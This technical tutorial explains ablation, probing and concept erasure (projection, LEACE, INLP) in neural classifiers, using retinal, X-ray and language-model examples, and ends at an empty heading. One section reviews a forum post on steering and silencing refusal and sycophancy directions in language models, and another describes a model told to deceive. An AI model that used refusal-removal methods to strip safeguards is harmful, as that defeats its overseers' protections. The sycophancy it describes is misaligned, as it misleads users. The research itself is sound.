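# Measuring a classifier's reliance on a feature by ablation, and what the remaining accuracy shows

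## What the measurement asks: does the classifier use the feature?

Ablation tests whether a neural network uses a particular piece of information. Researchers find the part of the network's internal activity that carries the information, replace it with zero or another neutral value, and measure how much worse the network performs. For classifiers, the usual measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. A large fall in AUC suggests that the classifier depended on what the researchers removed. Often the classifier keeps much of its performance, which may mean that it never used the information, but other explanations are possible.

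Consider a network that takes a photograph of the retina and returns a score for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models of this kind can predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from medical images far better than radiologists can. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) recovered age and sex from the internal activity of both retinal and chest X-ray models. Glaucoma is much more common in old age, so a classifier could get many cases right by giving old eyes a high score. It would then flag healthy 80-year-olds and miss 45-year-olds with the disease. When we ask whether a given classifier does this, age is the *feature*, the property it may be using, and glaucoma is the *label*, the thing it predicts. The classifier *relies* on age if its performance depends on the information about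 age inside it.

### Layers, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers call the numbers a layer computes *activations*, and the full list for one input is the layer's *representation* of that input. The last representation holds 1,024 numbers in the main chest X-ray network examined in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). A final step, the *readout*, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give a score.

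Suppose a classifier represents an eye with two numbers, one for visible damage to the optic disc and one for age in decades past 40, and its readout adds them.

| Eye | Diagnosis | Disc damage | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | glaucoma | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B | glaucoma | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | glaucoma | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | healthy | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| E | healthy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F | healthy | 1 | 3 | 4 |

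Real networks usually spread information about a feature such as age over many activations. The feature corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed set of weights with one for each activation. The amount of the feature in a representation h is the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … In the table, the age direction is (0, 1), the disc-damage direction is (1, 0), and the readout's own direction is (1, 1). Some features, such as the make of the camera if there are six makes, need several directions, which together span a *subspace*. The idea that a feature lies along a few straight directions is a working assumption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction researchers have found may be only one of several structures that carry the same concept.

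To check whether a representation contains a feature, such as a patient's age, researchers train a *probe*. They freeze the network, collect its representations for many patients, and fit a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict age from those representations. If the probe does well on new patients, the representations contain information about age that is easy to extract.

### Counting pairs: the AUC

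The AUC measures how well a set of scores ranks the cases. Take every pair made up of one glaucoma eye and one healthy eye. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the glaucoma eye has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the same quantity equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which gives it its name. Three glaucoma eyes and three healthy ones form nine pairs. Eyes A and B score higher than all three healthy eyes. Eye C, with a score of 5, scores higher than E and F but lower than D. The glaucoma eye therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.89.

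Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a threshold. If a clinic calls every score above 5 glaucoma, it catches A and B, misses C and wrongly flags D, so it gets four eyes out of six right. If every score is then halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but no eye reaches the threshold and accuracy falls to three out of six. A classifier can also have nearly the same AUC for two groups but different accuracy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) reports on a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.912 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.907 for older ones, yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it caught a larger share of the true cases among the younger patients and had higher overall accuracy among the older. The difference between the measures matters for ablation because deleting part of a representation can shift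 all the scores up or down together, which can sharply reduce accuracy at the old threshold while preserving the ranking.

### Information that nothing uses

If we change one weight in the example so that the readout multiplies disc damage by 1 and age by 0, the representation still contains every patient's age and a probe still recovers it perfectly, but age has no effect on any score. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an exact version of this construction for real networks, which appends extra information to the representation and gives it zero weight in the readout. For CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the appended information was 39 attributes. The AUC of the attribute probes rose by an average of 0.137, to 1.000, and no predictions changed.

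That construction is artificial, but trained networks carry unused information for ordinary reasons too. Some of it is left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues point out, and some comes through from the input. Glocker and colleagues showed that a probe can find a feature even in a network that never learned to use it. They froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict the patient's race. It reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 across three racial groups. They then did the same with a network trained only on everyday photographs and got 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of those two networks had learned to diagnose anything, so neither can have learned to use race in diagnosis. The X-rays contain information about race, and enough of it passes through the frozen layers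 for a new last layer to detect.

How strongly a model encodes a feature is also a poor measure of how much it may use that feature. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) concluded this about a medical model in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, and Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about a language model in *Amnesic Probing*.

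If the glaucoma scores rise with age, that doesn't show that the classifier uses age. Disease is more common in older people, so the scores would also rise with age if the classifier looked only at genuine signs of disease. Glocker and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their X-ray network, where younger patients clustered towards the output for "no finding". To find out whether a network uses age, someone has to change the representation and see what happens to the output.

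### The parts of a transformer

Much of this work concerns *transformers*, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are fragments of words or small patches of an image, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. That list is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains two kinds of part. *Attention heads* move information from one token to another. An *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and computes new features from the information already there. Both kinds of part add their output to the stream:

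new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

The representation at any depth is the sum of the input's initial encoding and everything that earlier parts have added. Because each part adds to the representation instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can bypass any single part and stays available to all later layers unless some part cancels it.

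A transformer also has a *normalisation* step, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a part takes it as input, so deleting one number can change the others. In a simplified version, normalisation shrinks the stream (3, 4), which has length 5, to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher sets the second number to 0 beforehand, normalisation turns (3, 0) into (1, 0), and the first number becomes 1 instead of 0.6.

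Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used a small image transformer to compare what a probe can extract with what affects the answer. Their network counted black squares and rectangles, with perfect accuracy on the test images. In the last layers, a probe on the token of a single object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but overwriting that token with its counterpart from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers the probe did much worse, yet the same swap changed the answer from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that by the last layers the attention heads have stopped carrying the count from the object tokens to the summary token that produces the answer. This was one network on a toy task, but it shows that a probe can do well on tokens that no longer affect the answer and poorly on tokens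 that do.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result in a full-sized language model. They studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the model's activations into thousands of components and deleted small groups of them. Deleting components that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly affected the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on group size. Deleting components that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The components that weighed heavily only in the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but a much weaker one than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

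### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

Deleting a feature tests whether it is *necessary*, meaning that performance falls without it. Adding the feature, or leaving only that feature active, tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. Huang and Chang's swap is closer to the second test, since it puts information in and checks for the matching answer.

When performance is measured by AUC, a feature can be sufficient or necessary to different degrees. In the table of six eyes, disc damage alone ranks six of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67. Age alone scores seven out of nine, or 0.78, counting each of its two ties as half. The sum of the two features gives 0.89. Either feature alone is sufficient to beat chance, so neither is necessary for that, but both are necessary to reach 0.89. A classifier can therefore use a feature and still do tolerably well without it.

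The result also depends on what the researchers test after the deletion. The most direct choice is a *fixed readout*, a classifier that they train before the deletion and then run unchanged on the altered representations. For the readout that adds the two numbers, deleting age leaves scores of 6, 4 and 2 for the glaucoma eyes and 5, 3 and 1 for the healthy ones, and the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.67. For the readout that gives age zero weight, the scores and the AUC stay the same.

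With a *refitted readout*, researchers train a new classifier on the altered representations and compare it with one trained on the intact ones. Sharma uses this method. On the intact table, a new readout could do better than simple addition by counting age double. The scores would then be 8, 12 and 8 against 7, 3 and 7, a perfect AUC of 1.0. Without age, its best AUC is 0.67. The drop is now 0.33, and it would be the same even if the original classifier had ignored age. A refitted readout measures how much information about the label the feature adds to the representation, so it cannot show whether a particular classifier used the feature.

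The remaining option is to test the *whole running network*. Researchers delete the feature in a middle layer and let all the later layers compute as usual, as Tiwari and colleagues did. This covers uses of the feature between the deletion and the output, but the later layers can also respond to the change, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### The experiment in four steps

Whichever of these the researchers test, the experiment has the same outline:

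1. Find the subspace that carries the feature, for instance from the weights of a probe.
2. Remove that subspace from the representation of every case.
3. Score the cases again.
4. Compare the AUC before and after.

The *remaining AUC* is the AUC after the deletion, and the *AUC drop* is the AUC before the deletion minus the remaining AUC. For the readout that adds disc damage and age, the drop is 0.22 and the remaining AUC is 0.67. Accuracy at the clinic's threshold does not show this change, because the readout classifies four of the six eyes correctly both before and after the deletion.

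In the table, the drop in accuracy shows reliance on age, because the second number contains only age. In a real retina network, the subspace that researchers label "age" may also contain signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of ageing. Deleting the subspace would then remove both, so the drop might not be due to age alone.

In this example, the remaining performance comes from disc damage, which you can check by reading down the column. You can't check a network with a thousand activations per layer by eye, and some of its remaining performance may still come from age, through a second copy in other directions or along a path that the deletion did not touch. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that even completely unchanged performance does not establish that the network left the information unused.

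## Choosing a direction and projecting it out

In the table of six eyes, age had a column to itself, so deleting it meant setting one number to zero. When a network spreads age over hundreds of activations, researchers pick a direction û, scale it to length 1, and subtract from each representation the part that lies along it:

h' = h − (h·û)û

If h = (5, 0) and û = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum h·û, called the *coefficient*, is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from h leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose coefficient is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. This *projection* changes the second activation from 0 to −2.4 because it changes every activation that has a nonzero weight in û.

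For several directions the formula becomes

h' = h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Uᵀh lists the coefficients, and multiplying by U turns them back into the vector to subtract. The right angles matter. Suppose we want to remove both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 0). Together these directions span the whole plane, so nothing should remain. If we subtract the two parts separately, we take away (5, 0) and (1.8, 2.4) and end up at (−1.8, −2.4), because the directions overlap and we have removed the shared part twice. Sharma, who removes one direction for age and one for sex, therefore converts them into a perpendicular pair first.

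Two subspaces with the same number of directions can hold very different amounts of a representation. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed a seven-dimensional "emotion" subspace from two small language models that were labelling tweets as positive or negative. In the smaller model, this lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 77.8%, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by 0.8 points. But the emotion subspace held 4.7% of the activations' squared length and the random ones 0.8%, so the emotion removal was about six times as large. They then removed only a fraction β of the emotion subspace, using h' = h − βUUᵀh, and chose β for each tweet so that the two removals were the same size. Removing emotion still lowered accuracy more, but the gap shrank to 2.4 points.

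### What to put in the feature's place

The projection formula sets the coefficient to zero, but zero need not be a neutral value. If the coefficient averages 2 across the dataset, we can set it to 2 instead:

h' = h − (h·û − 2)û = (5, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, −0.8)

Another option, *resampling*, replaces the input's coefficient with that of a different input picked at random. If the other input has a coefficient of 4, the result is (5.6, 0.8).

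When a fixed linear readout is applied directly to the altered representations, setting the component along the direction to zero or to its mean gives exactly the same AUC, because switching between the two shifts every score by the same amount. Resampling the component adds a different random amount to each score, so it can lower the AUC further. If the change is made inside a running network, zero and the mean can give different AUCs because the later layers are not linear.

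Setting the coefficient to zero assumes that zero means "absent". If the coefficient runs from 1 to 3 in every real input, the later layers never received a 0 in training, so nothing in their training determines how they respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablation in language models, notes that zeroing usually gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, unless training included randomly switching off layers. Setting the coefficient to its mean is safer for a feature like age, but for a feature with two values, such as sex, the mean can fall between the two groups, where no real input lies.

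Resampling always supplies a coefficient that occurs in real data, but the coefficient may not fit the rest of the representation, as when an 80-year-old's age coefficient is put into the representation of a 30-year-old's eye. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural representations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports such shifts in real networks, even for interventions along a single direction. The shift is harmless if the later layers' output doesn't depend on it, but it can make the result misleading if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

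*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation and resampling both keep whatever is the same for every input in the dataset. If all the images show retinas, these methods remove only the differences between eyes and keep the information that the image shows a retina.

Part of a measured drop can come from the replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate *deletion*, the removal of information, from *spoofing*, the damage done by inserting a value that passes false information to later layers. They searched for the constant that hurts the network least and compared it with zero, the mean and resampling in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 33% of the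 loss with the mean and 18% of the loss with resampling. All of these methods remove the same information, so the extra loss with the other three is due to spoofing. They tested whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the proportions may be different for a single direction.

Zeroing sometimes does less damage than inserting the mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less damage in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, likely because units in such networks are often exactly zero in normal use. In other cases the choice hardly matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reached the same conclusions about five language models whether it zeroed components or replaced them with means. Running both ablations takes little compute, and a result that appears with only one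 of them is probably due partly to spoofing.

### Finding the direction

The simplest method is to average the representations of each group and subtract one average from the other. For age, Sharma subtracts the average for patients under 60 from the average for those aged 60 or over. This *difference of class means* needs no training or tuning, but it includes everything that differs between the groups on average. If the older patients were photographed with a different camera, the direction also includes the effect of the camera. Splitting at 60 also treats a patient of 61 like one of 85. When Sharma instead treated age as a continuous number and used LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the removed feature, the AUC drop for one retinal model grew from 0.057 to 0.100.

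Another common choice is the weights of a logistic-regression probe. Training selects these weights to predict the feature well, so they can point in a different direction from the one in which the feature changes the representation. Suppose the first activation is age plus image brightness and the second is brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves age. Its direction is (1, −1), although age only changes the first activation. An eye with age 4 and brightness 1 has h = (5, 1), and projecting out the probe's direction gives (3, 3). An eye with age 0 and the same brightness has h = (1, 1), which the projection leaves unchanged. The original probe now scores both eyes as zero, but the first activation still differs by 2, half of its original difference, and a later layer can still use it. The difference of means points along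 (1, 0) here if average brightness is the same at every age, and projecting that direction out removes age completely.

Probe weights also depend on choices that barely affect the probe's accuracy. Most probes include *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Tiwari and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty for a truthfulness probe and compared the 30 components of the representation with the most weight to the top 30 for an unpenalised probe. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.62 at the weakest penalty to 0.07 at the strongest.

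Rescaling can cause a similar problem. Researchers often standardise each activation to the same spread before they train a probe, then divide the weights by the original spreads to return to the network's own scale. If two activations have spreads of 10 and 0.1 and equal weights, the converted weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the activation that hardly varies. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a similar case in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, trained to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The representations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which is very weak evidence about whether the network relies on the feature, because the deletion removed so little. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and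 Detection* warned in 2022 that removal methods built on a probe can leave the concept in place and, at worst, destroy all the features that the task needs.

*Principal components* are the directions along which the representations vary most. Finding them requires no labels, so whether the first one matches the feature depends on the dataset. In the models that Khan and colleagues studied, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance across emotionally neutral text. Removing it from their emotion directions brought them much closer to a separately derived sentiment direction. On tweets, the cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) rose from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model. Despite the better match, deleting the cleaned-up subspace lowered accuracy slightly less than deleting the raw one, by 8.7 points rather than 9.3.

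When the examples differ in little except the feature, these methods mostly agree. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template film review with positive or negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2-small, the mean difference had a cosine of 0.99 with the logistic-regression direction and 0.95 with the first principal component. They also trained a direction to change the model's output. In a larger model, swapping the coefficient along that direction flipped 54% of the answers on real reviews, compared with 17% for the mean difference. So the standard methods can agree closely on a feature's direction and still miss much of what drives the output.

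Researchers can also take directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each representation from a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit i has a direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ, and researchers delete the unit by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the representation. Unlike a projection, this subtracts nothing when the unit is inactive, even if the representation has a large coefficient along dᵢ. However, a unit may not match a single human concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Deepshik Sharma, 2026; not the Sharma of the retinal study) examined eight units in an aircraft classifier and found that the unit for landing gear also responded to engines. Blurring the part of the image where a unit was most active, along with its surroundings, changed 22% of predictions on average, but zeroing the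 unit changed none. The classifier's evidence was probably spread over several units, in which case deleting one at a time underestimates how much the classifier relies on the concept.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

A direction that predicts a behaviour well can still be the wrong one to delete. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this for two behaviours of language models, refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its author took directions from four model families, using both the difference of class means and logistic regression, and used each direction to *detect*, *steer* and *silence* the behaviour. Detecting meant classifying new representations by their coefficient along the direction. Steering meant subtracting growing multiples of the direction while the model wrote its answer and checking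 that the behaviour became steadily rarer. Silencing meant projecting the direction out and checking whether the behaviour became rarer.

The author reports that every direction detected its behaviour, with an AUC of at least 0.91 on new data, and that every direction could steer. Silencing gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | silences | silences |
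| Gemma-2, refusal | refusals rise by 3 points | silences |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | silences | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | does not silence | fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The Mistral row is weaker evidence than the others. In the paper's own table, the mean-difference direction has an AUC of 0.49 for Mistral, which is chance level and contradicts the claim that every direction detects. The Gemma-2 and sycophancy rows show the split more clearly, but a different method does better in each, so neither is reliably better.

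The author attributes the mean-difference failures to variation within each class that is correlated with the label. Suppose one activation represents refusal and another represents prompt length. Harmful requests average (1, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 3), which is mostly length. This direction can still be used to detect harmful requests, since they tend to be long. Steering along it also works, because a large enough step changes the refusal activation too. But a short harmful request at (1, 0) has a coefficient of only 0.32 along the normalized direction, so projecting the direction out leaves (0.9, −0.3), which retains 90% of the refusal signal.

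The remedy is to find the direction in which members of the same class vary most, remove it, and then take the difference of means again. The author calls this *whitening*. In the example, whitening removes length and leaves the direction (1, 0). Projecting that out moves the short request to (0, 0). On Gemma-2, whitening turned the 3-point rise in refusals into a 17-point fall.

That large change supports the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. Projecting out a mean difference always makes the two class averages equal on the data used to compute them. In the example, the average harmful request goes from (1, 3) to (0, 0) and loses all its refusal signal. The remaining refusals must therefore come from prompts or tokens that differ from the average, or from information elsewhere in the network. The explanation also doesn't account for why logistic regression failed on sycophancy,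 where whitening left the mean difference unchanged.

One procedure chooses between the plain and the whitened direction by computing the cosine between them. It uses the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened one otherwise. It then projects the chosen direction out at every token, and accepts it only if the behaviour falls by more than chance would explain. The cosine was 0.12 for Mistral, 0.54 for Gemma-2 and at least 0.92 for Llama-3. Across 22 test cases, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and flagged the other five.

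But the author chose the threshold of 0.80 on those same cases, and is least confident that it will carry over to other behaviours. The author also lists as limitations the small number of models and behaviours, the restriction to linear directions, and the possibility that later parts of the network rebuild what the projection removed. That last possibility weakens the post's premise that a model wasn't using a direction if deleting it changes nothing. The post reports no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point fall any cut of that size would cause.

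### Taking a truth probe apart

In the truthfulness study by Tiwari and colleagues, the full direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, and projecting it out flipped 18% of the model's answers. They also deleted small groups of the 16,384 units in a sparse autoencoder. They ranked these units by how closely each unit's direction matched the probe's and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the unit's activity shifted the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 units were in the top 100 of both rankings.

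Deleting 16 units that ranked high on both lists had two-thirds of the effect of deleting the whole direction. Deleting the 16 that best matched the probe had little more than a third of the effect, even though it removed more than twice as much of the representation's length (13.9% against 5.7%). The difference is better explained by activity than by the amount removed, since a unit can closely match the probe's direction but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 units by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends partly on activity, deleting them flipped nearly 18% of answers. This shows that the probe contained the information needed to find the important units, although its weights alone were a poor guide to them.

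Deleting the units changed the model's answers on 90 of 800 statements. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the model more honest. The deletion seems to have removed evidence for answering "True", whether or not that was the right answer. These results come from one layer of one model and one sparse autoencoder.

### Where to cut

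Even with a good direction, researchers must decide at which layers and tokens to remove it. Jiang found that removing it at the layer where a probe is most accurate, an obvious choice, did not do the most damage in any of the pretrained models tested. In a version of the small language model Pythia that was trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Mamba, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deletion lowered accuracy by less than one point. The largest drop was 46 points, at layer 19.

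Several layers may tie for best. In smaller models on the same task, probes scored 100% at several consecutive layers, so chance decided which one counted as the best. For one of these models, the relative drop in accuracy was 12–14% at one tied layer and zero at another. Reporting a single layer can therefore mislead, and it is safer to show the drop at every layer.

If a direction is projected out at only one layer, later components can write the feature back into the residual stream. Projecting it out at every layer prevents some of this, but each projection adds damage, and a direction found in one layer may represent something else in another. Tigges and colleagues therefore fitted a separate sentiment direction for each layer.

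The choice of tokens matters just as much, because networks move information between tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas removed 36% of the model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews, nearly half of what deleting it at every token and layer removed. Deleting it only at the emotional words would have missed this effect. The choice of positions matters in image networks too. When Deepshik Sharma zeroed a unit only at the position where it was most active, the score for the correct aircraft fell by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 for zeroing it at all 49 positions.

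A more mundane error is to find the direction in one set of numbers and delete it from another. Software libraries differ in what they return as "the representation at layer 5". A Mamba layer returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, and the stream after the layer is their sum. Jiang calculated that a researcher who saved only the earlier stream would be off by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. For some transformers, only the last item in the library's list has been normalised. Neither mistake produces an error message, and the probe still trains normally and the deletion still runs. A small drop in accuracy may therefore only mean that the researcher deleted the direction from the wrong numbers.

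## Removing everything a linear classifier can read

The example with age and image brightness showed that deleting a probe's direction can leave part of the feature behind. This also happens when activations are noisy, and in a simple case we can calculate how much of the feature remains.

Suppose two activations, x and y, carry information about whether a patient is old or young. Old patients average (1, 0) and young ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Within each group, both activations have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so a patient with an unusually high x usually has a high y too.

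A linear probe gives each patient the score ax + by. The average scores of the two groups differ by m = 2a, and the variance within each group is s² = a² + b² + 1.6ab. If we pick one old and one young patient at random, the difference between their scores has mean m and variance 2s². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(m / (√2 × s))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best probe is therefore the one with the largest m/s. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change their ranking, so we can fix a at 1. Then m = 2 and s² = 1 + b² + 1.6b, which is smallest at b = −0.8, where s² = 0.36. The best direction is (1, −0.8), with an AUC of Φ(2.36) = 0.991. y alone can't be used to tell the groups apart, because it has the same distribution in both. But x and y share much of their noise, and subtracting 0.8y from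 x cancels most of it.

Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves only the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1), so all we still know about a patient is the number 0.8x + y. Its group averages differ by 1.6, and its variance is 0.64 + 1 + 1.28 = 2.92, so s = 1.71. A refitted probe reaches an AUC of Φ(0.66) = 0.746. If we project out the difference of means instead, only y remains, and no classifier of any kind can do better than chance.

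| Direction removed | AUC of the original probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| the probe's own, (1, −0.8) | 0.5 | 0.746 |
| difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap can be much larger in real representations. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) used the language model BERT to turn short biographies into vectors. A linear probe identified the person's gender from these vectors with 99.1% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions of a logistic-regression probe, a new probe still reached 98.7%. When they removed the difference of means instead, a new probe reached 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

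### Equal averages

The difference of means works because a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average representation, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023). "Better" means a lower average loss, where the loss can be any convex penalty for wrong scores, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression.

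For one half of the proof, suppose every group has the same average representation μ, and take any linear classifier with score w·h + b.

1. Within each group, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function.
2. The average score in every group is w·μ + b, because the groups share the same average representation.
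3. The classifier's average loss is therefore at least that of a classifier that gives everyone the score w·μ + b, which is a constant guess.

For the other half, we start from the best constant guess and check whether a small weight on some activation would lower the loss. In logistic regression with two groups, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights there is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and p is the share of cases in group 1. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step along their difference lowers the loss.

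This result concerns loss and doesn't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every set of weights. Suppose three old patients have values of −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three young ones all have 0. Both groups average 0, yet the young patient has the higher value in six of the nine pairs, so reversing the sign gives an AUC of 0.67. A probe trained with a convex loss won't find this direction, because using it doesn't reduce the loss. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, a fully trained logistic probe outputs the same score for every case and gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. That AUC confirms that the code works but doesn't measure how well the method removes the feature from other data.

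The condition also determines how many directions researchers need to remove. K groups have K averages, and the deviations of these from the overall average, weighted by group size, add up to zero. The last deviation therefore follows from the others, so together they span at most K − 1 directions. Researchers need to remove one direction for sex, with two values, and up to five for six makes of camera.

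For a continuous feature such as age, only one direction has to be removed, the direction of its covariance with the activations, but the guarantee is narrower. A linear regression can no longer predict age, though average activations can still differ between age groups. If patients aged 50, 60 and 70 have values of 0, 1 and 0 on some activation, its covariance with age is zero, even though it identifies the 60-year-olds perfectly.

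### Fit, project, repeat

Before this result, the common solution was to keep deleting probe directions until no new probe worked. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in a loop:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the feature.
2. Project its directions out of every representation.
3. Fit a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

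In the example with two activations, the first pass removes (1, −0.8) and leaves an AUC of 0.746. The second pass removes (0.8, 1), the only direction left, which empties the representation. INLP has erased y along with the feature, whereas removing the difference of means would have preserved y.

INLP can remove far more directions than necessary. Elazar and colleagues used it to remove information about whether a word begins a phrase. This feature has two values, so removing one direction would have been enough, but INLP removed 36. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. Equalising the averages took out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP took out 360, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

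R-LACE, a 2022 method by some of the same researchers, fixes the number of directions to remove in advance. To choose them, it trains a linear classifier to recover the feature while adjusting the projection to make that classifier fail. On BERT's representations of biographies, R-LACE reduced the feature's recoverability to near chance with only a small change to the vectors, but it needs gradient-based training and took about 100 times as long as LEACE.

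### How LEACE works

LEACE, which Sharma used on the retinal models, calculates the erasure directly from averages and covariances, with no classifier to train:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The terms act from right to left:

- h − μ subtracts the average representation.
- W *whitens* the result, meaning that it rescales and mixes the activations until every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. (The LessWrong post used the same word for removing a single direction.)
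- P keeps only the part that lies in the directions along which the whitened group averages differ.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening, which turns that part back into ordinary activations.

LEACE then subtracts this part from h. With two groups the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where d is the difference of means and w is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE uses the probe to measure how much to subtract, and then subtracts it along the difference of means.

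In the Gaussian example, w = (1, −0.8), d = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0) if the groups are the same size. For a patient at (2, 1), the probe gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and LEACE moves the patient to (0.8, 1). Projecting out the difference of means would move them to (0, 1). LEACE can keep the 0.8 because that part of x is predictable from y, which does not differ between old and young patients. Across all patients, the average squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with the plain projection.

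Belrose and colleagues proved that, among all maps that consist of a linear step plus a constant and that equalise the group averages, LEACE changes the representations least in average squared distance. The same map is still the best if we weight some activations more heavily when measuring the distance. On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

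Researchers don't always want the smallest change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. If age and glaucoma overlap, this protects the evidence for glaucoma, but it may also keep the part of the age information that the classifier was using.

### Amnesic probing and its revision

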